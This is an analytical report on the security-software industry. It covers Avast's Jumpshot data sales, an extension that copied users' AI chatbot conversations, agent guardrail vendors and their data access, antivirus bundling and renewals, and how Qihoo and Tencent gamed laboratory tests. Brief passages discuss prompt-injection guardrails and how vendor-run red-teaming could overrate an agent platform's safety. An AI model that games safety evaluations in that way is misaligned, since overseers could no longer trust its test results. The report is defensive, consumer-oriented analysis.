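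In April 2024 the regulator's president rejected Avast's appeal and added, in UOOU's *Decision*, that the data concerned about 100 million users. Avast went to court, and Prague's municipal court (Městský soud v Praze, 2025) confirmed that the company had committed the offences but struck out the number of users and the amount of the fine. The court noted that Jumpshot had other sources of data and that the president had not properly explained why all 100 million people should count as Avast users. According to Gen Digital's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the authorities have returned the fine, and both sides have appealed. A Dutch foundation's collective claim is still pending, and Gen has settled a British one for an amount it calls immaterial.

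### Avast's defence

An Avast spokesperson said the company disagreed with the FTC's "allegations and characterization of the facts" and had closed Jumpshot voluntarily, according to The Record's *FTC hits Avast with $16.5 million fine*. No regulator had ordered the closure, but it came five weeks after the FTC demanded documents.

Avast made a fuller case to the Czech regulator, saying that Jumpshot produced statistics on trends, that users could opt out, and that businesses needed an independent source because Amazon and Google do not share what happens on their own sites. The last point has some force, since a small seller on Amazon might benefit a good deal from outside figures on what shoppers search for. But totals would have given the seller those figures, and the Omnicom contract provided for far more than totals.

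Avast neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, so the FTC's account of the buyers remains an accusation, although it quotes from the contracts. The Czech finding is stronger evidence than anything in the Office Depot case because a court upheld it over Avast's objections. However, it covers only Avast's transfers to Jumpshot, not what Jumpshot's clients did with the data.

### Urban VPN

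In December 2025 Koi, a security firm, reported that a browser extension called Urban VPN Proxy was copying its users' conversations with AI chatbots. A VPN routes a person's internet traffic through another server to hide where it comes from. The extension was free, had a 4.7-star rating, and carried a "Featured" badge that Google gives to extensions it has reviewed. Its store page advertised "AI protection" that would check prompts for personal data and chatbots' answers for suspicious links.

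Koi found the copying code in version 5.5.0, which came out on 9 July 2025. Browsers update extensions automatically, so existing users received it without doing anything. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of several other chatbots, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script substituted its own versions of the browser functions that send and receive data, so every prompt and answer passed through it. The extension then sent the text to Urban VPN's servers, along with timestamps and conversation IDs.

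The copying continued when the user switched off the VPN or the protection feature, and only removing the extension stopped it. A user could see a warning about typing an email address into a chatbot while the extension sent the whole conversation, including the address, to Urban VPN.

Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the publisher, counting the Chrome and Edge versions separately. One was an ad blocker and another was described as a "browser guard". Together the eight had just over eight million users, six million of them on the Chrome version of Urban VPN Proxy. People who installed more than one may be counted twice.

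Urban VPN had disclosed some of this. The consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" and gave protection as the reason for processing it. The privacy policy, as Koi quotes it, includes "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes". In the same policy, Urban VPN told users that it shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated company that Koi describes as a data broker. But on the Chrome store page, the developer declared that it did not sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this data collection technically disclosed but far outside what users expect. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen.

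Urban VPN had not replied to a request for comment when CyberInsider covered the findings, and the extensions were still in both stores.

Koi had a commercial interest in the story. It sells companies a product that watches for dangerous browser extensions, and its report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Like Office Depot, Koi profits from alarm, but it published the extensions' IDs, the version number, the names of the scripts and the addresses of the servers, so other researchers could examine the same version and check its claims. Its evidence is weaker for what happened after the text reached those servers. Koi writes that the conversations were sold, but it infers this from the privacy policy and BiScience's business. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* more cautiously describes potential selling.

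### What a product watching an agent can see

Urban VPN's protection feature was a simple guardrail that had to read prompts and answers to work. Products that protect AI agents have access to more data, because agents take actions as well as exchange text.

When an agent handles a company's supplier invoices, a guardrail reads the employee's request, the invoice email, any attachments and the agent's reply. A gateway between the agent and its tools receives the details of each action, such as the amount and destination account of a payment, along with the bank's response. If the gateway logs in to those systems for the agent, it also handles the passwords or access keys. An audit product stores all of this in order. Whoever holds the log knows the company's suppliers, prices and bank details, and perhaps which invoices it is disputing.

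Such a log would be harder to anonymise than Avast's data. Avast tried to remove identifying details from web addresses, which have a fairly regular format, and failed. Emails and contracts mention people and companies in ordinary sentences, and even with the names removed, the remaining facts can identify a company, as when a rival recognises a supplier's price list.

Chatbot conversations are also more revealing than browsing histories. A browsing history may show that someone read about breast cancer, whereas a conversation may include their test results and what they have not yet told their family.

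Corporate buyers are less exposed than households because they can write limits on data use into their contracts. Neither Avast's extensions nor Urban VPN was designed to protect companies' agents, so they show what consumer vendors did with similar access, but not whether any enterprise vendor has sold such data.

### Retention, training and sharing

The Avast record shows which contract terms matter to a company that buys agent protection. The first is how long the vendor keeps the data. Jumpshot kept all its data until it closed, so a client that signed up in 2019 could have bought records from 2014. A fixed deletion date limits what a vendor, or its next owner, can sell later.

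Sharing clauses need more care, because a vendor may promise never to share customer data and then exempt data that it has "anonymised" or "aggregated". Avast's privacy policy had a good definition of anonymous data, as data "that cannot be reversed into personal data", but the company passed on data that did not meet it. The FTC's order has a more practical definition, under which data counts as de-identified only if nobody can reasonably link it to a person or device, and if the company forbids re-identification, does not attempt it, has technical safeguards against it and guards against accidental release. A customer could copy that wording into a contract with an agent security vendor and extend it to cover companies as well as people.

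Training is the hardest of these uses to judge because it can improve security. New prompt injections turn up in live traffic, and a guardrail trained on attacks against one customer can protect the rest, much as antivirus telemetry does. But deleting a log does not remove what a model has learned from it, and language models can sometimes repeat passages from their training text. This is a good reason for an order like the FTC's to cover models and algorithms along with the data. A customer might reasonably let the vendor train only on text that the guardrail has flagged as an attack. That text would still include false positives, which are the customer's own harmless documents.

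Someone also has to check that a contract is followed. Jumpshot prohibited some of its buyers from re-identifying people but never checked whether they complied. A company that sends its agents' traffic to a vendor's cloud has much the same problem because it cannot see what happens on the vendor's servers. It can avoid this by running the guardrail on its own machines and blocking the guardrail's outgoing connections. An engineer can test that block in a few minutes, but it also keeps the vendor from seeing new attacks and means the company has to install updates by hand.

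## Norton, Microsoft Defender and the bundling of antivirus

Avast's data sales depended on users who never looked at a setting. Antivirus companies have relied on similar inattention to sell the software itself. They attached the product, or the charge for it, to computer purchases, downloads of other programs, expiring subscriptions and automatic updates. Microsoft later used the same method on a far larger scale by building an antivirus into Windows. That left many households better protected and took away the paid vendors' best argument for buying their software.

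### Trials on new computers

People who buy a Windows laptop often find a trial of McAfee or Norton already on it. The vendor has a contract with the computer maker, and the buyer is asked to pay when the trial ends. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at these deals in 2022, when Norton's owner, then called NortonLifeLock, was buying Avast. According to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by NortonLifeLock inc. of Avast plc* (2022), vendors compete hardest for new customers because people who have moved from an introductory price to the full one seldom leave. The leading vendors often keep 80% to 90% of these customers each year.

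That retention rate explains why a vendor will pay to have its software preinstalled on a laptop. Suppose a subscription costs $100 a year at full price and 85% of customers renew each year. A customer pays full price for 6.7 years on average, or about $670. If one laptop buyer in twenty becomes such a customer, each laptop is worth about $33 to the vendor before costs. If only half of customers renewed each year, each laptop would be worth $10. So a vendor with a high renewal price and passive customers can outbid one with a better scanner.

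Vendors have similar deals with broadband companies. In Britain, TalkTalk had one with F-Secure and Sky had one with McAfee, according to the CMA's *Provisional findings* from the same inquiry.

Antivirus companies also promoted their products through free downloads. For years, Adobe's download page for Flash Player, which many websites needed to show video, had a pre-ticked box for McAfee Security Scan Plus, and anyone who did not untick it got both programs. Security Scan Plus checked whether the computer had up-to-date protection and promoted McAfee's products to people who lacked it.

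These bundles reached people who would never have looked for an antivirus, at a time when the protection in Windows was poor. They also meant that a commercial deal between two companies determined which antivirus the customer had.

### Automatic renewal

In June 2009 McAfee and Symantec, which then owned Norton, each agreed to pay New York State $375,000 over automatic renewal charges to customers' credit cards. The state's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had found that the companies did not properly tell customers that their subscriptions would renew and they would be charged again. That information was "hidden at the bottom of long web pages" or in the fine print of licence agreements, according to a state press release quoted in SC Magazine. Both companies agreed to disclose renewal fees more clearly and give customers an automated way to opt out, as The Register's *Symantec, McAfee cough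 up $750,000 on auto-renewals* (2009) reported. They also had to notify customers electronically of each renewal and refund anyone who asked within 60 days of the charge. Symantec said it had spent two years making its renewals more transparent.

The settlement did not ban automatic renewal. Computerwoche reported that a customer later sued Symantec, claiming it had renewed a licence without first offering a chance to decline.

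Nine years after the New York settlement, the CMA began investigating the same practice in Britain. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, had complained that companies in several industries overcharged loyal customers. The CMA asked for Norton's research into how customers responded to the renewal and pricing information on its website, according to SCL's *CMA takes court action against Norton for withholding information in auto-renewing investigation* (2021). Norton withheld some of the information, and in March 2021 the CMA went to court to get it, which it had never had to do in a consumer protection case. Norton settled in June, so no court decided whether it had to hand over the information.

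McAfee had settled the month before. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and they accepted much the same terms:

| What changed | McAfee (May 2021) | Norton (June 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds after the first 60 days | For the remaining months, backdated to customers refused in 2020 | The same |
| Price | Say upfront if the second year costs more | The same |
| Ending the contract | Make automatic renewal easier to turn off | Automate refunds |
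| Inactive customers | No specific commitment | Contact those who have not used the product for 12 months |

A customer who paid £84 for a renewal and noticed it after five months could get £49 back under the new rules, compared with nothing under the old ones. The commitment to write to inactive customers matters because a security program regularly contacts its vendor for updates, so the vendor is well placed to know who has stopped using it. Before the commitment, Norton did not have to tell those customers that they were still paying.

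A reasonable argument for automatic renewal is that customers who forget to renew an antivirus may lose protection without noticing. That argument was stronger in 2009 than it is now, because Windows now turns on its own antivirus when another one lapses. It also does not justify charging renewing customers much more than new ones. Brian Krebs, a security journalist, tells relatives who use Norton to let the subscription end each year and buy it again as new customers, because that is much cheaper.

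### Norton Crypto

In July 2021 NortonLifeLock began offering Norton Crypto inside Norton 360, its main security package. Norton Crypto mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum while the customer's computer was idle, provided the computer had a suitable graphics card. At the time, computers mined Ethereum by competing to solve puzzles that helped confirm transactions, and the winners received new coins. NortonLifeLock kept 15% of the proceeds.

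Few people noticed until January 2022, when the writer Cory Doctorow tweeted that the miner would run by default. NortonLifeLock replied that the feature was "opt-in" and never ran without the user's permission. According to Krebs on Security (2022), however, Norton 360 had installed the program on customers' computers, and many customers found it hard to remove. The company told them to turn off "tamper protection", which stops malware from disabling Norton, and then delete NCrypt.exe.

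Customers were angry that a security product contained a miner, because an antivirus is supposed to remove the mining software that criminals secretly install on people's computers. "Norton should be DETECTING and killing off crypto mining hijacking", one wrote on the company's forum. Others could not withdraw their earnings. The coins went into a Norton wallet, and customers could move them only to an account at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The system blocked any withdrawal too small to cover the network's transaction fee.

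Mining uses a lot of electricity, which the customer paid for, and this cost was less visible than Norton's 15% fee. If a computer mined $1 of Ethereum a day and used 90 cents of electricity, Norton would receive 15 cents and the customer 85, leaving the customer 5 cents worse off. Norton made money whenever the miner ran, even if the customer lost money. It told customers that it did not guarantee a financial benefit and listed energy costs among the reasons.

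NortonLifeLock did disclose the fee and ask for consent before mining, which makes Norton Crypto much more defensible than Avast's data sales. How-To Geek argued that Norton was not technically doing anything wrong as long as the feature stayed off by default and the company was upfront about it. But the offer reached millions of people through a program they had installed for safety, and many of them knew nothing about cryptocurrency. *500M Avira Antivirus Users Introduced to Cryptomining* (Krebs on Security, 2022) reported that NortonLifeLock had also added a similar miner to the antivirus software of Avira, a company it had bought in January 2021.

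The scheme continued despite the complaints until September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it confirmed transactions and could no longer be mined. Norton disabled the feature from 14 September, then removed the program from customers' computers through an automatic update. On its support page, last edited in 2024, Norton still said it was evaluating other cryptocurrencies but had no definite plans to restart.

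### Microsoft builds an antivirus into Windows

In 2009, Microsoft released Security Essentials, a free antivirus that users had to download. Starting with Windows 8 in 2012, the company built an antivirus called Windows Defender, now Microsoft Defender, into the operating system, and kept Security Essentials for older versions of Windows.

The built-in product was bad for years. AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, has scored Microsoft's antivirus for protection, performance and usability every two months, with a maximum of six points for each. The protection scores for Defender in AV-TEST's *Windows Defender* include these:

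| Test | Protection score (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | 2 |
| December 2013 | 0 |
| June 2015 | 0.5 |
| October 2015 | 3.5 |
| December 2016 | 4.5 |
| December 2017 | 6 |
| April 2026 | 6 |

From June 2013 to June 2015, Microsoft's two products scored 0 or 0.5 for protection in thirteen tests in a row. A zero meant they did much worse than the competition, although they still stopped some malware. They got full marks for usability in all thirteen, but that score mainly reflects false positives, which are rare in a program that flags little. When protection improved in 2017, the usability score fell to 4 for three tests before recovering. The protection score has not been below 5.5 since December 2017.

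Microsoft told the CMA that it had improved Defender mainly to compete with other operating systems, since Windows needs to be secure to be worth buying. It also said it "does not mind" if a user chooses another antivirus. Microsoft's Windows income does not depend on scaring users into renewing, and false alarms make Windows look worse.

### Kaspersky's complaints

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, complained about Microsoft to Russia's competition authority in 2016, and to the European Commission and Germany's cartel office in June 2017. It accused Microsoft of abusing its dominance in operating systems to push users towards Defender and obstruct other vendors, according to Fortune's *A Top Cybersecurity Firm Just Filed Antitrust Charges Against Microsoft* (2017).

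Kaspersky's most concrete charge was that when people upgraded to Windows 10, Windows disabled the antivirus they had chosen and turned on Defender. Microsoft admitted that it disabled some programs but said it did so only briefly, according to Thubron's *Kaspersky drops antitrust complaints against Microsoft*. Kaspersky also called Microsoft's software "inferior". That had clearly been true two years earlier, but in June 2017 AV-TEST gave Defender 5.5 out of 6 for protection.

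Kaspersky dropped the complaints in August 2017, after Microsoft agreed to change Windows. The Register's *Kaspersky drops antivirus antitrust complaints against Microsoft* (2017) lists the concessions. Microsoft would give antivirus companies more time to test their programs before each new version of Windows and let them use their own alerts to ask customers to renew. Windows would also replace its easily ignored notice about expired subscriptions with one that stayed until the user renewed or picked another product.

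Two of the three concessions concerned subscription renewal. Kaspersky needed customers to see its request for payment, and Microsoft controlled what Windows displayed. No authority ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the law.

Five years later, the paid vendors had the opposite incentive. NortonLifeLock and Avast needed to convince the CMA that their merger would leave enough competition, so they argued that operating systems were now serious rivals. The CMA agreed. It found that Norton, Avast and McAfee together had about three quarters or more of paid sales in Britain, which would normally be a concern. It cleared the merger anyway, partly because Microsoft's built-in protection had become, in the words of the CMA's press release, "as good as many" of the specialists' products.

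### The remaining gap

Recent tests support that judgement. For its *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026), the London laboratory SE Labs exposed eleven products to the same 100 attacks between April and June 2026. Of these, 75 were widespread threats from websites and emails, and 25 were targeted attacks that used established hacking techniques.

| Product | Widespread attacks stopped (of 75) | Targeted attacks stopped (of 25) |
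|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Premium | 75 | 25 |
| McAfee Total Protection | 75 | 24 |
| Norton 360 | 75 | 23 |
| Avast Free Antivirus | 75 | 23 |
| Microsoft Defender | 75 | 22 |
| Webroot Antivirus | 75 | 15 |

Defender let through three of the 100 attacks and Norton two, a difference that could easily be luck with so few attacks. Four products did worse than Defender, including TotalAV Premium, which let through six. Yet TotalAV and Microsoft were both among the seven of twenty products that won the top award in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026). So a household can't be sure that a paid product that beats Defender in one test will beat it in the next.

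Defender still has weaknesses. AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough*, a commentary from the same Austrian laboratory, reports that without an internet connection Defender detected 89.2% of malware samples, against 98.6% for several others, so it missed nearly eight times as many. Its protection against fraudulent websites also works best in Microsoft's own browser and mail programs, so people who use Chrome or Firefox may get less of it. And if every Windows computer relies on one antivirus, an attacker who gets past it can get past it everywhere. These are fair points, although a laboratory that tests competing antivirus products has an interest in many of them existing.

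### What the paid vendors sell now

A vendor that charges for something Windows includes has to offer more. In 2017 Symantec bought LifeLock, which monitors customers' personal details for signs of identity theft. Two years later it sold most of its business-security division to Broadcom for $10.7 billion and renamed itself NortonLifeLock. Norton 360 now also includes a VPN, and some versions search for the customer's details among stolen data on criminal websites. Avast, which had made most of its money by selling upgrades to users of its free antivirus, already sold a package of security, privacy and computer tune-up tools. In 2021 it launched another, Avast One, in free and paid versions. Gen Digital, formed by the merger of NortonLifeLock and Avast, has since added MoneyLion's consumer finance business.

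Most rivals told the CMA that customers prefer bundles because they are simpler. A freelance reviewer told it that separate products were typically better than bundled ones, but that people chose bundles for convenience and apparent value.

The extras are no easier to judge than the antivirus was. A customer can see an alert that a password has appeared in stolen data, and the alert may well be accurate, but they can't tell whether a year of monitoring prevented any theft. Which? told the CMA that people's awareness of online threats was often "driven by fear and concern", and that they were slightly better informed about antivirus than about VPNs and identity protection. The vendors therefore moved towards products that customers understood even less.

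Defender also hurt paid vendors less than its scores would suggest. Norton kept 85% of its customers in 2020 and 2021, after Defender had scored nearly full marks for three years. If buyers could see quality, an equally good free product should have taken many more of Norton's customers. Microsoft has also found that people will pay for more than the free version, and in June 2022 it launched Defender for Individuals, which it includes with paid Microsoft 365 subscriptions.

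### Agent protection from the companies that make agents

Companies that make AI models and agent platforms have started building in protection much earlier than Microsoft did. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, for an undisclosed price. Promptfoo's software attacks AI systems to find weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks, and OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its tools. OpenAI planned to build the testing into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version.

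Promptfoo sells protection against attacks as well as tests. It uses the weaknesses it finds to write rules that block similar attacks, according to the company-research site Sacra. It also works with other firms' guardrails, including Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, a cloud service whose Prompt Shields feature looks for direct and indirect prompt injection.

Microsoft includes Defender with Windows at no extra charge, but it sells Azure AI Content Safety separately and charges by the amount of text checked. Microsoft also hosts many of the agents that need checking. An agent platform can therefore both supply the risk and sell the remedy, a position Microsoft mostly avoided with Windows.

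There is a good case for welcoming protection that comes with the platform, since nobody needs to frighten customers into buying it and there is no trial to expire. OpenAI can train its models to resist injected instructions, or limit what an agent may do until an employee approves, whereas an outside guardrail can only filter the text that goes in and out. The guardrail's maker also loses business if agents become safe without it. Other developers have built protection into their own products too, as Anthropic did with the automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code.

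The argument against bundling is that the company that sells the agent also reports on how safe it is. Office Depot had a reason to report problems that did not exist, whereas a platform owner has a reason to find few, because each one makes its main product look worse. The results could mislead even if the owner did not cheat. If OpenAI trained its models on the attacks that Promptfoo generates, which would be a sensible way to improve them, Promptfoo's reports would make those models look safer than a test with different attacks would. OpenAI has a strong interest in avoiding a disaster on Frontier, and nothing suggests that it has softened any test, but a customer could not tell from a clean report whether it had.

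Defender's history gives some support to both arguments. Microsoft built an antivirus good enough to make a paid one unnecessary for many households, but this took about five years from Windows 8, and for much of that time the built-in product scored close to zero. People could see this because AV-TEST ran the same tests on Microsoft's product as on everyone else's and published the scores. According to AV-Comparatives, Microsoft now gives outside antivirus vendors deep access to Windows and requires them to hold certificates from independent laboratories.

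Buyers of agent platforms could ask for the equivalent. An outside guardrail needs to see an agent's tool calls before they happen and be able to block them, as the platform's own guardrail can. If an update switches outside guardrails off, or gives them less information than the built-in one, their makers will have the same complaint as Kaspersky. Promptfoo's open-source version lets a customer test a Frontier agent without going through OpenAI and add attacks that OpenAI did not write. This works only while OpenAI keeps the public version up to date.

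Companies with agents from several suppliers will still need outside products, because a platform's protection usually covers its own agents best, much as Defender works best with Microsoft's own browser. Households are more likely to use whatever protection comes with their agent, or whatever their antivirus company adds, as Norton has done in Norton 360. A corporate purchasing department should notice a renewal that a household would miss, and it can refuse extras like Norton Crypto, but it would have more trouble noticing that its agent platform has overrated its own guardrail.

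## How antivirus test scores are produced and how vendors gamed them

Laboratory scores like those that tracked Microsoft Defender's improvement are the best evidence of quality that most antivirus buyers have, and vendors use them in their advertising. Vendors also have some influence over the scores, because they pay the laboratories, sometimes supply the software for the test, and under some schemes decide whether the result is published. In 2015 three laboratories found that two Chinese vendors had tuned their products to the tests.

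### How a laboratory runs a test

To test antivirus products, a laboratory first needs malware. AV-TEST searches the web for new threats, trades samples with other organisations and runs honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers. It then uses outside data on how common each threat is to choose the most important ones, its technology chief said in AMTSO's *Interview with Maik Morgenstern at AV-Test*. AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, is an industry body whose members include security vendors and test laboratories. Morgenstern said no laboratory can draw a truly random sample of threats because nobody has a complete picture of those in circulation.

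AV-Comparatives examines tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year and discards many because they duplicate others, have gone offline, or cannot harm a fully updated Windows 11 computer, according to its *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026). Since January 2026 it has counted exactly 100 attacks a month. It runs slightly more than that, then removes some that every product caught, starting with the oldest. This slightly lowers the score of any product that missed an attack. For example, a product that missed two of 110 attacks would have scored 98.2%, but it scores 98% after ten are removed.

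Every product then runs on an identical computer. MRG Effitas (2026), another testing company, sets up one clean copy of Windows and clones it for each product. Like AV-Comparatives, it normally leaves consumer products on their default settings because most home users never change them. AV-Comparatives lets vendors choose the settings for business products, since a company's IT staff would normally adjust them.

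In AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test, computers running different products all open the same malicious address at the same time, often within minutes of the laboratory finding it. Testing them together prevents any vendor from having extra time to learn about the attack. Each product can use all its defences, whether by blocking the address, scanning the downloaded file, or stopping the program once it starts acting maliciously. The laboratory then checks whether the malware changed the system.

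Virus Bulletin, a British testing and certification body, uses a simpler method for its VB100 certificate called static testing, which shows files to the product without running them. This leaves out defences that work on web addresses or on a program's behaviour, and Virus Bulletin warns readers in its *VB100 FAQs* not to use the grades to compare products. A product that catches 87% of files this way may protect its users as well as one that catches 99.5%, because its other defences may stop the rest.

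Static testing takes so little work per file that testers can use very large samples, which matter most for measuring false positives. Suppose one product wrongly flags one harmless program in 100 and another flags one in 10,000. In a test with 100 harmless programs, the worse product has a 37% chance of flagging none. In a test with 100,000, it would flag about 1,000 and the better product about ten. Virus Bulletin allows a false positive rate of at most 0.05%.

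Without a check on false alarms, a vendor could get an excellent protection score by blocking every unfamiliar file. AV-Comparatives therefore lowers the awards of products that raise many false alarms. According to AV-TEST's *Certified Security*, a product needs 10 of 18 possible points for the laboratory's seal and 17.5 to be a "Top Product". A product with full marks for speed and usability could earn the seal with one point out of six for protection, so a buyer learns much less from the seal than from the protection score.

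### Who pays

AV-Comparatives lets vendors enter its main public tests for free. It charges them for detailed feedback and the use of its logos, and also gets money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and universities (AV-Comparatives' *Funding*). It has sold these services since 2008 and states that the fees do not influence results (AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure*). A laboratory that licenses logos earns more when more products win awards, but a logo that every product carries is worth little. Only seven of the twenty products in AV-Comparatives' spring 2026 consumer test won the top award.

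Virus Bulletin charges the vendor for each VB100 test and does not normally test a product without the vendor's agreement. Once a public test has started, Virus Bulletin publishes the result even if it is bad, unless something went wrong with the test itself.

AV-TEST's contracts initially run for two years unless the parties agree otherwise, and vendors may use the logo only after paying in full, according to the *General Terms and Conditions (GTC)* (2024) of SITS Deutschland, which runs AV-TEST. AV-TEST lets a vendor advertise with its certificate for 12 months after the test, so a seal on a website may describe how the product did against last year's attacks.

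SE Labs funds its comparative tests by selling consultancy to vendors. Vendors must agree to publication before such a test begins, because only one can come first. For a report on a single product, by contrast, the vendor pays for the test and decides whether to publish after seeing the result (SE Labs' *Public and private testing*).

In SC Media, David Harley, a researcher at the antivirus company ESET, described the main laboratories as constantly negotiating with vendors who are also their customers. He thought this helped keep everyone honest. Vendors do have a legitimate role, because laboratories make mistakes that a vendor with access to the samples can find. AV-TEST gives vendors all the samples and log files so that they can repeat the test.

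AMTSO's testing standard formalises this role. A laboratory that follows the standard must show vendors its test plan in advance, keep to that plan and let vendors comment on the results. One laboratory later challenged this power over testing in court. AMTSO confirmed in *AV-Test Windows Consumer Test Series 2026* (2026) that the first four rounds of AV-TEST's 2026 consumer tests complied. Compliance shows buyers that AV-TEST followed the agreed procedure, but not that its attacks resemble those they will meet.

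### Qihoo 360's two configurations

In March 2015 the Chinese vendors Qihoo 360 and Tencent both ranked in the top six in AV-TEST's results, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015). On 30 April AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin issued a joint statement accusing Qihoo of submitting products that behaved very differently from those its customers used.

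Qihoo's antivirus had four scanning engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. In every version Qihoo submitted for testing, an engine licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender was on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, was off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions available to users in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. The laboratories said those users got "a considerably lower level of protection" and were more likely to see false positives, according to extracts in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*.

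Qihoo had also put versions with the test settings on seemingly public parts of its own websites, so a tester who avoided special copies and downloaded the product there would still have received the wrong configuration. When the laboratories asked Qihoo to explain, it admitted some smaller adjustments, such as sending the test computers' queries to servers close to the laboratories. It confirmed that the engines differed only after several more requests.

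The three laboratories withdrew every certificate and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo denied shipping a different version to testers and said it would stop taking part in their tests (South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*). In a statement quoted on the trading site MQL5, it said it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the product. It also blamed cultural differences, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

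Qihoo's denial may have been literally true, since any user could change the engine settings and the program itself may have been the same. But this is a weak defence because the laboratories test default settings, which most people keep. If Qihoo had declared the configuration at the start, the laboratories would not have needed to ask several times.

Vendors of agent security products could give testers stricter settings than customers more easily than antivirus vendors could, because many guardrails run on the vendor's own servers and the tester would have no second copy to compare. A tester could get around this by buying the service under another name.

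### Tencent and Baidu

Qihoo responded by accusing two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of submitting special versions too. The laboratories found that those versions differed from the public ones, but that the differences gave no advantage and the vendors had acceptable reasons for them. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported that the differences might even have put the products at a disadvantage.

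Within days the laboratories found that Tencent's product was also skipping the files and programs AV-TEST used in its speed test, so it finished sooner and scored higher. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, said the product's performance had improved sharply from one month to the next (iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*). Skipping those files gave ordinary users almost no benefit and left a gap in their protection, because malware disguised as one of them could escape scanning.

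The list of skipped files seemed to change whenever AV-TEST changed its test programs. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said the product's telemetry made it hard to keep a test secret. The laboratories also stripped Tencent of its 2015 awards and were still examining Baidu at the time, according to The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015).

AV-TEST's current contract requires vendors to promise that the software they supply for comparative tests is identical to what they distribute. This rule prohibits Qihoo's method but not Tencent's, because Tencent had put its shortcuts into all recent public versions. A laboratory can catch a vendor doing that only by changing its test without warning and seeing whether the score drops.

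The two cases do not show how common cheating was. The laboratories found them by investigating one suspicious vendor and noticing one implausible improvement, so a vendor that cheated more modestly might have gone undetected.

### One miss or three

Even a fairly run test can mislead, because good products miss so few attacks. Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic tied for the best score, 99.8%, in AV-Comparatives' business test of March to June 2026, according to J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up*. The test had 400 attacks, so each missed one.

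If one product misses one of a laboratory's 450 test attacks and another misses three, they score 99.8% and 99.3%, and the first vendor can advertise that it beat the second. But if the products were equally good, each of the four misses would be as likely to fall on one as on the other, like a coin toss. Four coin tosses split three to one or four to nil in ten of the sixteen possible sequences, so equally good products with four misses between them would show a gap at least this large 62.5% of the time.

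A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true protection rates that fit a result reasonably well:

| Misses in 450 attacks | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.2% to 100% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 98.8% to 99.99% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 98.1% to 99.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 96.2% to 99.1% |

The intervals for one miss and three misses overlap almost entirely. A laboratory would need about 3,500 attacks, nearly eight times as many, to have an 80% chance of telling apart two products with true rates of 99.8% and 99.3%. The intervals also assume that the attacks are a random sample of those that users face, so the real uncertainty is larger.

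AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products against 400 attacks from February to May 2026. Defender blocked 99% and raised no false alarms, while ESET blocked 98.5% and raised two, according to users discussing the results in MalwareTips' *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026). Defender therefore missed four attacks and ESET missed six. If two equally good products missed ten attacks between them, the split would be at least that uneven about three times in four. One user explained that AV-Comparatives sorts products into clusters because small gaps often mean nothing. Yet Defender fell into the top cluster and ESET into the next, and only Defender won the top award. Any boundary between clusters can separate nearly identical products.

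A pass mark creates the same problem. The Polish laboratory AVLab awards its "Excellent" certificate to products that block at least 99.6% of malware. Its March 2026 test used 421 samples (AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026)), so a product could pass if it missed one sample but would fail if it missed two. A product that truly blocks 99.6% of malware would pass this test about half the time.

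Larger gaps are more informative. In SE Labs' test of 100 attacks between April and June 2026, Kaspersky stopped all of them and Webroot stopped 90. If the two products were equally good, all ten misses would fall on the same product only once in 512 tests. All of Webroot's misses were among the 25 targeted attacks, so the test also shows where it is weak.

### Certificates that list only the winners

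AV-Comparatives names every product in its main consumer tests, but in some of its certification tests it names only those that pass. One such test covers process injection, in which malware hides by running its code inside another program. To pass in 2026, a product had to prevent or detect at least two thirds of the attacks with no false positives. AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026) describes vendor participation as "broad" but reports that very few products passed. AV-Comparatives lists reports for two products, CrowdStrike Falcon Enterprise and Fortinet FortiEDR.

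When a test's published list includes only the products that passed, a buyer can't tell whether a missing product failed or was never entered. Suppose 40 vendors sell this kind of product, 16 enter and two pass. Of the 38 missing from the list, 14 failed and 24 never entered. The 14 that failed can truthfully say that no published test found their product lacking.

The same rule applied to a May 2026 test of how clearly business products report the stages of an attack. AV-Comparatives (2026) named nine certified products, including ones from Bitdefender, ESET and Kaspersky, and left out any that failed. It said there was "no cherry-picking" in its results. That may be true of the reports on those nine, which cover each of the attack's 14 stages, but it isn't true of the list of products.

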